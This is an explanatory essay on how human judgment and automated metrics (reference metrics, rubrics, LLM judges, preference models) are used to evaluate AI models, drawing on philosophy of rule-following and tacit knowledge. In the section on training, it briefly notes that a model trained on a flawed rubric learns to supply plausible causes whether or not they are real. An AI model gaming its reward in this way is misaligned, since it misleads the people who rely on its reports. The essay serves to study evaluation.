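# Human Judgment and Automated Metrics in the Evaluation of AI Models

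## What is compared: human judgments and automated scores

Evaluating an AI model means deciding how good its outputs are. In human evaluation, experts, users or paid raters read the outputs and judge them. An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without a person judging the particular output. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey of metrics for generated text, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note that researchers treat human evaluation as the standard, but that it is expensive and hard to scale. So for decades researchers have built metrics meant to approximate it. But skilled judges rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words. It is not obvious that a number can capture a judgment that nobody has managed to codify as explicit rules someone else could apply.

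Suppose a hospital ward manager asks a model for a one-page report on last quarter's infections. The model writes that infections rose by 20%, adds a table of monthly totals, attributes the rise to lapses in handwashing and recommends refresher training. An infection-control doctor doubts the explanation. Without being told to look for it, she notices that the rise began the week the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test, so many of the extra cases may be ones the old test would have missed. The manager's evaluation, also a human judgment, differs from the doctor's. She is pleased because the report is short, clear and ready for her nine o'clock meeting.

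A reference-based metric measures how closely the output resembles an answer that someone has accepted as good, here perhaps a report that a hospital analyst wrote from the same figures. BLEU, an old metric from machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference and penalizes outputs that are too short. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so a paraphrase can still score well. But an output can closely resemble the reference and still have a serious flaw. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", which they mark at 25 out of 100 although half its words are right. The infection report could likewise match the analyst's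 almost word for word but omit the sentence about the laboratory.

An executable check is a program that passes or fails an output. The most common kind is a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Proof checkers are another kind. For the infection report, a program could add up the monthly totals again and confirm that the text fits on a page. The report passes both checks, but they don't evaluate its explanation.

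A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. For example, it might give two points for stating the change since the previous quarter, two for a plausible cause, and one for a recommendation. People can apply a rubric, but developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares outputs, with or without a rubric. The ward report gives handwashing as the cause, which is plausible, so it gets all five points unless the rubric also includes a criterion about changes in testing. A capable LLM judge with access to the ward's records might raise the testing issue even without that criterion.

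Finally, developers train a preference model on people's past choices to predict which output they would prefer. It returns a number without reasons, and the number depends heavily on who made the choices. A model trained on ward managers' choices would probably score this report highly, while one trained on infection specialists' choices might not.

### Why developers want numbers

The first reasons to use automated scores are cost and speed. A team that compares new versions of a model every day cannot assemble a panel of doctors each time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 50,000 verdicts from five LLM judges for a study they describe as small.

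Developers also want a score that stays the same when they compute it again. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, had ten annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, and ran its own rubric-based LLM judge ten times on each. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for the judge. This comparison is somewhat favorable to the judge, because the human scores came from ten different people and the automated scores came from one judge run ten times. Repeatable scores can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel. Tencent's judge did better. Asked in effect which of two translations was better, it matched an expert-revised standard on 59.9% of pairs, more often than seven of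 the ten annotators did.

The last reason is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and an algorithm shifts it towards those with higher scores, so every output needs a score. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, match the kinds of score to training methods. Executable checks are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, written criteria applied by a language model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A flaw in the metric then affects the model's behaviour as well as its reported score. For example, a model trained on the five-point rubric above will learn to supply plausible causes, whether or not they are the real ones.

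### Checking a metric against people

To validate a metric, researchers collect human judgments and metric scores for the same outputs and measure how well they match. Percentage agreement is the simplest measure. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart tracings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. But two people who label at random will agree some of the time too, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

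κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. One obstetrician calls 30% of the tracings abnormal and the other 45%, so pₑ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If doctors accept 95 of 100 reports, a metric that accepts every report agrees with them 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

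The natural baseline for a metric's agreement with people is inter-rater agreement, or how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI models, an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Experts often agree much less than this. The judge and the people also have to be compared with the same kind of label, but researchers often compare the judge with a single label merged from several people's ratings and compare the people only with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead holds out one rater at a time and compares that rater with the median of the rest. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, fell significantly below this human baseline on every criterion.

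Agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing how ties are counted. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares human and LLM preferences between research ideas. Two LLM judges gave exactly the same answer as people in 63.7% and 65.0% of comparisons, while people gave the same answer as each other in only 44.0%. If only directly opposed choices count as disagreement, all three figures rise to 90% or more.

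When the scores lie on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation is a weaker requirement than agreement. If a judge scores every output exactly one point lower than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges for both correlation and agreement. Thirty-six had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 reached the top tier on kappa, the measure of agreement.

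If the order is what matters, Kendall's tau measures it directly. Take every possible pair among n items. A pair is concordant if the metric and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Tau runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Several versions of the formula handle ties differently, and the choice between them can reverse a conclusion about which metric is better. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gets every tie right but swaps the last two translations, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second metric scores the translations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, missing all six tied pairs. Three versions of tau that a leading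 translation competition had used give the second metric 1.0 and the first, which is better, 0.78. The paper recommends using the share of pairs that a metric gets right, including ties, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

AUC (area under the curve) suits yes-or-no outcomes such as accepted or rejected. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen unpreferred one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two accepted reports score 8 and 5 and two rejected ones score 6 and 3, the accepted report scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

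### Single outputs and whole models

Any of these measures can describe agreement between the metric and people at two levels. Item-level agreement concerns single outputs, while system-level agreement concerns the ranking of whole models after averaging each model's scores over many outputs. In this invented example, three models each write four reports, and each cell gives the human score followed by the metric's score, both out of ten.

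| Report | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 5 | 6 / 7 | 4 / 6 |
| 2 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| 3 | 9 / 9 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 4 |
| 4 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 4 / 5 |
| Average | 8.00 / 7.25 | 6.75 / 6.75 | 5.00 / 5.25 |

On average scores, the metric ranks the models A, B, C, the same order as the human scores, so tau is 1. Each report also allows three pairwise comparisons between models, 12 in all, and the metric gets six right, the number expected from random guessing. Its scores on single reports differ from the human scores by as much as three points, but the errors go in both directions, so no model's average is off by more than 0.75.

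Han and Kim found that LLM judges can agree weakly with users on individual comparisons and still rank models accurately. They gave the judges 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with the users' votes with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30, yet each ranked the nine models with a tau of 0.89, which means that 34 of the 36 pairs of models were in the right order. The kappas probably make the judges look worse than they are, because each human label was one vote from one user. The sample also excluded tied votes but let the judges declare ties, so every tie they declared counted as a disagreement.

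Averaging does not correct every metric, though, because it cannot remove errors that consistently go in the same direction. In the same study, GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, and it favored Anthropic's models far more than the voters did. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a more extreme case in search, where human assessors placed certain reference rankings of documents above everything that LLM-based ranking systems produced, and LLM judges completely reversed that order.

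Averaging also works better for some qualities than for others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of how models behave. The correlation on single outputs ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Human and LLM ratings agreed substantially better when averaged for each of the 25 models, but agreement on deference remained poor.

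The best metric can depend on whether the task is to rank whole systems or to score single segments of text. At WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine translation competition, LLM-based raters did best at ranking translation systems, while simple reference-based metrics did best on single segments. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising and could not fully explain it. In the 2026 results that the Tencent team reproduces, the strongest LLM-based raters led at both levels, but the organizers had changed the statistic used for single segments since 2025.

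A hospital choosing which model to buy can use a metric that is right only on average, but a manager checking whether this morning's report is sound needs one that is accurate for individual outputs. Training also relies on item-level accuracy because it scores outputs one by one.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who doubts that metrics can capture expert judgment may mean that experts cannot put their judgment into words, that no program can check it, or that no machine can learn to predict it from examples. These claims require different evidence, and each can be true even if the next is false.

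An experienced analyst may sense that the totals in a table are wrong without being able to say what tipped her off. A program that adds up the columns catches the same errors in a different way, so a judgment she cannot explain can still be easy to check. Such a program can exist only if someone can write down a rule that gives the same verdicts, even if she cannot. Writing the program means stating that rule, so Spangher and colleagues treat formulas as a special case of text.

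A "program" here is a fixed procedure that someone writes to test for a named property. A model trained on examples also runs on a computer, but nobody has to name the property first. Spangher and colleagues compared the two approaches on judgments people had already made in everyday life, including votes on stories in an online writing forum. Written criteria, including those that programs could check, predicted the votes with an AUC of about 0.67. A model trained on the stories and votes still had an AUC of about 0.73 after the researchers corrected for misleading cues. Neither figure is high, but the model learned something about readers' responses that the criteria missed. The researchers do not claim to have shown that this is tacit knowledge. In the hospital, the doctor's inability to explain a rejection would be a reason to distrust a rubric, but we could not infer from it how well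 a preference model could learn from a few thousand of her rejections.

For humor, by contrast, criteria stated in words capture more of people's judgments than programs do. On a joke forum, stated criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable part of the votes, but across the humor tasks, programs recovered only about a third of what stated criteria could. People can apparently explain much of why a joke works, but most of that explanation is hard to turn into a fixed test.

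A judgment can also be easy to state but impossible to predict from past examples. If the hospital decides today that every report must name the laboratory method, anyone can state the rule and a short program can check whether a report follows it, but a model trained on last year's choices has no examples of the rule to learn from.

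## Arguments that rules always need judgment to apply them

The five-point rubric for the ward report gives two points for a plausible cause, so the grader has to decide whether lapses in handwashing are a plausible cause. The hospital could add a definition: a cause is plausible if it began before the infections rose and could produce a rise of that size. The grader would still have to decide whether a few weeks of careless handwashing could produce a rise of 20%. Philosophers since the eighteenth century have argued that writing more rules never removes this need for judgment.

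### The regress of rules

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), at A132–134/B171–174 in the standard numbering. By judgment he means the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. His argument runs:

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person must tell whether the case falls under it.
2. A second rule could explain how to tell, but the person must then apply that rule too.
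3. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules.
4. So at some point people apply a rule without a further rule to guide them.

Kant concluded that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it from instructions. He wrote that a doctor may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still misapply them, either because he lacks natural judgment or has had too little practice with examples and real cases.

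However, the series need not end in judgment in Kant's sense. A computer's circuits make it execute its basic instructions without looking up further instructions on how to execute them. So the regress shows that applying rules requires something besides rules, but in a machine this can be a mechanism. The hospital's difficulty is finding a mechanism that responds to plausibility, which is much harder than finding one that responds to page length.

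Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used a similar regress argument against a theory of skill he called the intellectualist legend. According to this theory, doing something intelligently means first considering a proposition about how to do it and then acting on that proposition. A chef, for example, recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle objected that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever start, but people do act intelligently, so the theory is false.

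He found the regress at two points. A man about to rescue a swimmer has to think of a relevant maxim and not, say, a cooking recipe, and picking it out already takes intelligence. The man must then fit the maxim to the situation, and a maxim is too general to cover every detail, so a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a poor general.

Ryle also pointed out that practice usually comes before theory. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning, and witty people who cannot give a recipe for a joke can still distinguish good jokes from bad ones. But Aristotle did succeed in writing rules down, so the lack of written rules for a skill is weak evidence that nobody could write them.

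Ryle's distinction between satisfying criteria and applying them may be the most useful part of his chapter for metrics. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it does not notice and correct its own lapses. A hospital might want an evaluator that does. But to match the doctor's verdicts, a metric only has to satisfy the standard, as the clock does, and Ryle's regress is no reason to think that it can't.

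Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked the regress itself in *Knowing How* (2001). Someone who opens a door by turning the knob shows that she knows that turning it opens the door, and she doesn't have to say this to herself first. If people can use knowledge of a proposition without a separate act of considering it, no regress begins. Stanley and Williamson also argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, you know how to ride a bicycle if you know that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, and you think of that way practically, as something to do.

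Ryle's defenders reply that this misses his target, the claim about a prior act of considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* argues that recent work of this kind has misappropriated Ryle and ignored most of his arguments. That complaint is partly fair, but Ryle also wrote that we cannot define knowing how in terms of knowing that, so Stanley and Williamson were disputing something he held.

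Even if they are right, their theory does not help someone writing a rubric. A cyclist may know a proposition that she can express only by pointing at a rider and saying "that is a way to do it". The infection-control doctor may likewise know that *this* is how a rise looks when the laboratory has changed its test, but a ward manager would not gain that knowledge by reading her sentence in the rubric.

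### "Add 2"

The regress concerns people who consult rules. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asked a more basic question about what makes one way of following a rule correct. He imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue number series. The pupil follows the order "+2" correctly in tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to go on, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil is puzzled because he thought he was going on in the same way.

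Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally hears "add 2" as we would hear an order to start by adding 2 and to raise the step by 2 at every thousand. Written as functions that take each number to the next, the two rules are:

Teacher: next(x) = x + 2

Pupil: next(x) = x + 2 if x is below 1000, x + 4 if x is from 1000 up to but not including 2000, x + 6 if x is from 2000 up to but not including 3000, and so on

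The functions give identical answers throughout the tests. Testing up to 5000 would rule out this pupil's rule, but not one that changes at 5000. The teacher could instead explain the order, for example by telling the pupil to write the next but one number every time. But the pupil may also interpret "next but one" differently after 1000. The argument is that any finite set of examples fits more than one way of continuing, and that the learner must know how to apply any explanation in words. Stating a rule therefore does not by itself determine what counts as following it.

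Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. The function "quus" gives the sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. Kripke asks what fact about you makes 125 the correct answer to "68 + 57", and 5 wrong, given what you meant by "plus" in the past.

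Your past answers cannot settle whether you meant plus, and neither can any instructions you gave yourself, since a sceptic can reinterpret those too. Kripke also rejected an appeal to your dispositions, meaning what you would have answered if asked. Dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes, so knowing what you would say does not establish what you ought to say. He made the same point about calculating machines, which can break down, and whose behaviour alone does not settle which outputs are errors. On the solution he found in Wittgenstein, no fact about you in isolation makes it true that you meant plus. Other people count you as meaning plus when your answers agree with theirs often enough.

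Many philosophers think Kripke misread the book. Wittgenstein states the paradox that every action can be made to fit a rule, but he traces it to a misunderstanding and writes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp when they follow a signpost without wondering which end points the way. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, also denies that the argument is sceptical. He says we are right to be confident that ordinary pupils will write 1002, but wrong to think that an inner mechanism guarantees it. Our confidence rests on the fact that people find the same things similar. On both readings, written words determine a practice only for people who already tend to understand them the same way.

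Wittgenstein argued that communication requires people to agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. People agree almost perfectly on how to apply the rule "add 2", and mathematicians do not dispute whether someone has followed it. People agree much less on many of the judgments that AI metrics are meant to match. For example, the people who compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same answer less than half the time. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste, and some from readers interpreting the same words differently.

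As an objection to metrics, though, the argument proves too much, because it applies to addition as much as to elegance. If it showed that no machine could give the answers people give, it would also show that no machine could add or continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and calculators can do both.

Wittgenstein also allows that people can arrive at the same continuation in different ways. Shown the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, one learner tries formulas until n² + n − 1 fits, another notices that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a third just carries on with 41. In the right circumstances, we say that each of them knows how to go on. Wittgenstein also holds that a teacher who explains "the same" through examples and practice communicates no less than he knows himself. Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins, by contrast, argue that skilled people know more than they can say.

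### Why no list of features makes a vase graceful

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, offered an explanation of why "graceful" is so much harder to pin down than "add 2", even if every rule needs judgment. He called a term aesthetic if people need taste or perceptiveness to apply it, as with "graceful", "delicate", "garish" or "tightly-knit". Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can see that a vase is pale, thin and slightly curved, but some of those people will not see that it is delicate.

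Sibley granted that a vase is delicate because of features like these. He denied that they ever serve as conditions for using the word, and he made the claim precise by comparing several kinds of concept. "Square" has necessary and sufficient conditions: four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but there are features that count towards it, such as mastering facts or solving chess problems, and someone who has enough of them is undeniably intelligent. Being good at chess never counts against it. A legal contract follows from an offer and an acceptance unless something like fraud or duress cancels it. Terms like "delicate", he argued, lack even these looser conditions:

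1. If some list of non-aesthetic features were sufficient for delicacy, anyone who learned that an unseen vase had all of them would have to accept that it was delicate.
2. However long the list, the vase might turn out to be insipid or anaemic, since pale colour, slimness and lightness are typical of those qualities too.
3. So no list of non-aesthetic features is sufficient.

Sibley supports the second premise with examples. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. A shade that makes one painting delicate may spoil another. A failed imitation of Degas can be closer in line and colour to a successful one than either is to a good Fragonard. He did not think a richer vocabulary would help, because the same difficulty would arise even if critics replaced colour words with thousands of exact samples.

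Sibley allowed some exceptions. A painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish, so features can rule an aesthetic term out even though they cannot establish it. With some glassware, thinner may just mean more delicate, and a sufficiently gruesome description of a face may settle that it is ugly. Sibley treated cases like the last two as marginal. Others disagreed with him about how far aesthetic terms have conditions. He cites Helen Knight, who held that features such as a turned-up nose and a pointed chin are criteria for a face being piquant. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later article that sides with Sibley, adds the qualification that people can often define one aesthetic term using others. A rubric could likewise explain "graceful" as "light and flowing", but its reader would still need taste to apply those words.

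Sibley also describes a man who closely resembles an automated metric. The man has no taste and wants to hide it, so he studies many examples, works out generalizations from them and frequently says the right thing. Sibley thinks he is only guessing. A slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any moment, and he would not notice if we used a made-up explanation to tell him that something was delicate when it was not.

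Sibley claims that his tasteless man does not understand what delicacy is, which seems right. He also claims that the man's verdicts would be unreliable, but gives no evidence for this beyond the general point that small changes matter. Such changes cause the most trouble for someone working from a short list of features. A system that takes in the whole image can in principle respond to a change in a single curve. Only testing would show how often it is right, and Sibley concedes that even the tasteless man would often be right.

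### McDowell on what a kind person knows

McDowell made a parallel claim about ethics. A kind person, he argues, has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. It is tempting to suppose that the knowledge consists of general principles. The person would combine a principle with the facts of the case and deduce what to do. McDowell denies that anyone could write the principles down:

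1. If a set of rules captured a person's moral outlook, then applying the rules mechanically would never give a result that the person, on reflection, found wrong.
2. However carefully people draw up such rules, cases will turn up where the mechanical result does strike them as wrong, and this need not be because they have changed their minds.
3. So no set of rules captures the outlook.

McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for one's friends explains the action. But other concerns could have applied, and on another evening acting well might have meant putting someone's rights ahead of a friend's feelings. McDowell thinks nobody can write a fixed ranking of concerns in advance that would settle every such conflict. The kind person sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters. The infection-control doctor did something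 similar when she picked out the date of the laboratory's switch. The hospital can add that date to its rubric, but next quarter the important fact may be that the ward took in patients from another hospital.

The argument depends on the claim that exceptions will always turn up, which McDowell does not prove. He says it should seem plausible to anyone not prejudiced by the belief that consistent judgment must consist in following a formula someone could state, and he uses Wittgenstein to attack that belief. He reasons that since even "add 2" depends on shared responses, the lack of a formula for kindness does not show that kind people are inconsistent. This is a good defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it does not establish that there is no formula.

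Weaker rules might also hold despite the exceptions. The rule that breaking a promise always counts against an action can be true even when saving a life counts for more. A person would still need judgment to weigh the considerations. McDowell thinks that weighing is often the wrong picture. In his view, when a courageous person has reason to stay in spite of danger, the danger is no reason to leave at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. He describes this as the reason to stay silencing the other consideration.

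Silencing is a problem for a rubric that adds up points. The rubric gives the ward report two points for a plausible cause whatever else is true, but the doctor may give the handwashing explanation little credit because the test changed. A more complicated formula could include that interaction, so the example counts only against formulas with fixed points.

### Must there be a pattern?

McDowell's thesis became a starting point for moral particularism. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons*, particularists hold that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the truths about right and wrong. In this strong form, particularism would also rule out a computer program that gave the correct moral verdict in every possible case. Because a program is a finite text, "an act is wrong if this program outputs 1" would be a finite principle without exceptions, even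 if the program ran to millions of lines and nobody understood it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be something for such a principle to capture. They begin from the way that plain descriptive information changes our moral judgments. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that it saved a life and judge it right, and we change our minds again on hearing that many more people died as a result. Their argument against particularism goes roughly as follows:

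1. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply the words to new cases, and can do so correctly.
3. If right actions had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, the examples would give no guidance about new cases.
4. So there is a descriptive pattern that right actions share, and competent speakers have picked it up.

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) is a limited defence of particularism against these three authors. Concepts apply to things because of how those things are, so it would be very odd to call one action right and another wrong if they were alike in every descriptive respect. But each complete description could still have its own verdict without there being any pattern among the verdicts. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to share nothing that a purely descriptive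 vocabulary could pick out. The argument from learning is a greater threat to shapelessness, because nobody can learn a patternless list of verdicts from a few entries and then extend it correctly.

McDowell had already suggested a way to answer it. He agrees that people need remarkably little teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, with some surrounding talk, and then goes on to new ones. But it would be at least as remarkable if the pupil guessed a universal formula from so little. He prefers to say that the teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, which it can do because pupil and teacher already share a human nature and a way of life. On this view, there is a pattern in what we call kind, but perhaps only people who care about others' feelings can see it. An observer with none of our concerns might study a complete physical description of every kind act and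 find nothing that the acts have in common.

This is a good answer to the claim that learning requires a pattern in descriptive terms alone, but a weaker reason to expect machines to fail. If people who share an outlook respond to new cases in regular ways, a system might predict their verdicts by learning how they respond, though the regularity might be as complicated as human psychology. A model trained on human writing and human choices also differs from McDowell's outsider, because its examples already reflect what people find similar. Neither side of this debate settles whether that gives the model enough of the outlook to judge new cases as we do.

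The pattern argument gives no reason to think that the pattern can be written down. English speakers recognize ungrammatical sentences they have never heard before, but most could not state the rules. A pattern that people learn from examples may be far too complex for a rubric.

### What this means for rubrics and trained models

A rubric needs a competent reader. Spangher and colleagues list "compares to appropriate baselines" as one criterion for academic papers, and only someone who knows the field can tell which baselines are appropriate. When they tested how well stated criteria predict people's choices, they used a language model to apply the criteria they had not turned into programs. The result therefore depends on both the wording of the criteria and how that model interpreted it, and a different reader might do better or worse with the same wording.

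A reader can score consistently without having understood the rubric. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 1004 after 1000, and would do so every time. Similarly, an LLM judge that returns the same score on ten runs may be following a rule that matches the intended one on ordinary reports but differs from it on unusual ones.

These arguments don't rule out a computable function that matches the reader's verdicts, and for texts of limited length, one trivially exists. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible reports of up to 3,000 characters. Suppose the doctor, with this quarter's ward records in front of her, would reach a settled verdict on each. A table of every report and her verdict would then be finite, and a program that looked up the answers would always agree with her. Nobody could build the table, since the observable universe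 contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But because it exists in principle, any obstacle must lie in finding a program of manageable size from the limited number of verdicts she has time to give.

Wittgenstein's example applies to that search because a few thousand verdicts fit many different functions. Which one a model learns depends on what its design and earlier training lead it to treat as similar. Suppose the hospital trains a preference model on the doctor's verdicts from years in which the laboratory never changed its test. One function that fits those verdicts rewards naming any plausible cause that came before the rise. Another also rewards checking how the laboratory counted the cases. The model may have learned either, and the hospital would find out which only when a report like this quarter's arrived.

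## Arguments that skilled judges know more than they can say

The hospital could ask the doctor which of these functions she has in mind. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher who had trained in medicine, would have expected her to give only part of an answer. Gelwick's *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine* retells a story from one of Polanyi's lectures. A psychiatrist showed his students a patient having a rare kind of fit, and they argued over whether it was true epilepsy or a hysterical condition that resembles it. He told them it was a true epileptic seizure, but that he could not explain how to recognize one and they would have to learn by further experience.

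### From clues to a face

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When you recognize a friend in a crowd, you have focal awareness of her face as a whole and subsidiary awareness of the shape of her eyes, lips and chin, which you rely on without attending to. In Polanyi's terms, you attend *from* these clues *to* the face. The clues matter to you only through the face they form together, which he called their meaning.

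He used this to explain why paying attention to the clues can ruin a skill. You cannot focus on a clue while relying on it to focus on something else. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may no longer be able to play. If you say "table" twenty times while attending to the movements of your lips and tongue, the word stops meaning anything.

You might still be able to list the clues later, when you are not using them. Polanyi accepted that people can do some of this. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, which can help in training. But *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives several reasons why the list stays incomplete. Some clues are too slight to notice in isolation, and some never reach consciousness. A clue also looks different once you isolate it. A list of parts omits how they fit together, so someone who has practised every part of a skill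 must still learn to coordinate them. Finally, the reader has to connect the words in the list with things in the world, a problem similar to the one in the regress arguments.

Faces illustrate the difficulty. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other facial features. A witness picked the closest ones, and the police assembled them into a composite picture, which served as only one clue among others. Even a real photograph was not always enough to identify someone. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognized him only in a film that showed him walking about.

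Like Sibley's vase, this is good evidence against short lists of named parts but weaker evidence against software that compares patterns across a whole image.

Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but when asked, they named the wrong ones. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960. The subjects knew something they could not tell, but the experimenters could have told them, since they had chosen the shock syllables. The hospital might likewise discover by experiment a clue that the doctor uses but could never have named.

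Polanyi's broadest claim was that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because somebody always has to understand a statement and apply it. He gave the example of a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. If the bicycle tilts by an angle α while moving at speed v, the rider must steer towards the tilt along a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v² / α

Nobody learns to cycle by memorizing a formula for balance, but an engineer could build such a formula into a bicycle that balances itself. Polanyi's claim is about what people can do with explicit knowledge.

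He rejected the idea that a computer could generate thought and feeling, and said we should refuse to ascribe them to a machine even if it perfectly reproduced the outward actions of a mind. In saying this, he concedes a good deal to anyone building a metric, which, like Ryle's clock, only has to give the right result.

### From rules to cases

Polanyi described what a skilled person does, and the brothers Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, described how people acquire skill. They set out five stages in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a research report for the US Air Force. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), a later summary, illustrates the stages with the example of a driver.

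The novice shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 miles an hour. Anyone can apply this rule, but it makes the car stall on a hill. The advanced beginner shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, a sound she has to learn from examples. The competent driver notices more than she can deal with, so she picks something to concentrate on. When she leaves the motorway on a curve, she thinks about her speed and works out whether to brake. On the same curve, the proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide what to do about it. The expert's foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount, without her comparing alternatives.

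On this account, the date stood out to the infection-control doctor because she had seen many outbreaks and many false alarms, not because she ran through a checklist that included changes of laboratory method.

The Dreyfuses tested chess played too fast for much calculation. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result comes from one player and shows only that he did not need conscious calculation to play well. He may still have been following rules without being aware of them.

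Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, thought that experts follow rules that have become automatic, like the steps for tying a shoe. Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from specialists, so building one resembled writing a rubric by interviewing doctors. But when Feigenbaum suggested rules to experts, they would agree and then add that anyone who sees enough patients learns that the rule isn't true after all. He complained that "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, compare these experts to Plato's Euthyphro, who claimed to know what piety was but gave Socrates examples when asked for a definition. In their view, an expert's knowledge consists of the special cases. Learners start with rules and end with cases, so an interviewer who asks an expert for her rules is asking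 for something she no longer uses.

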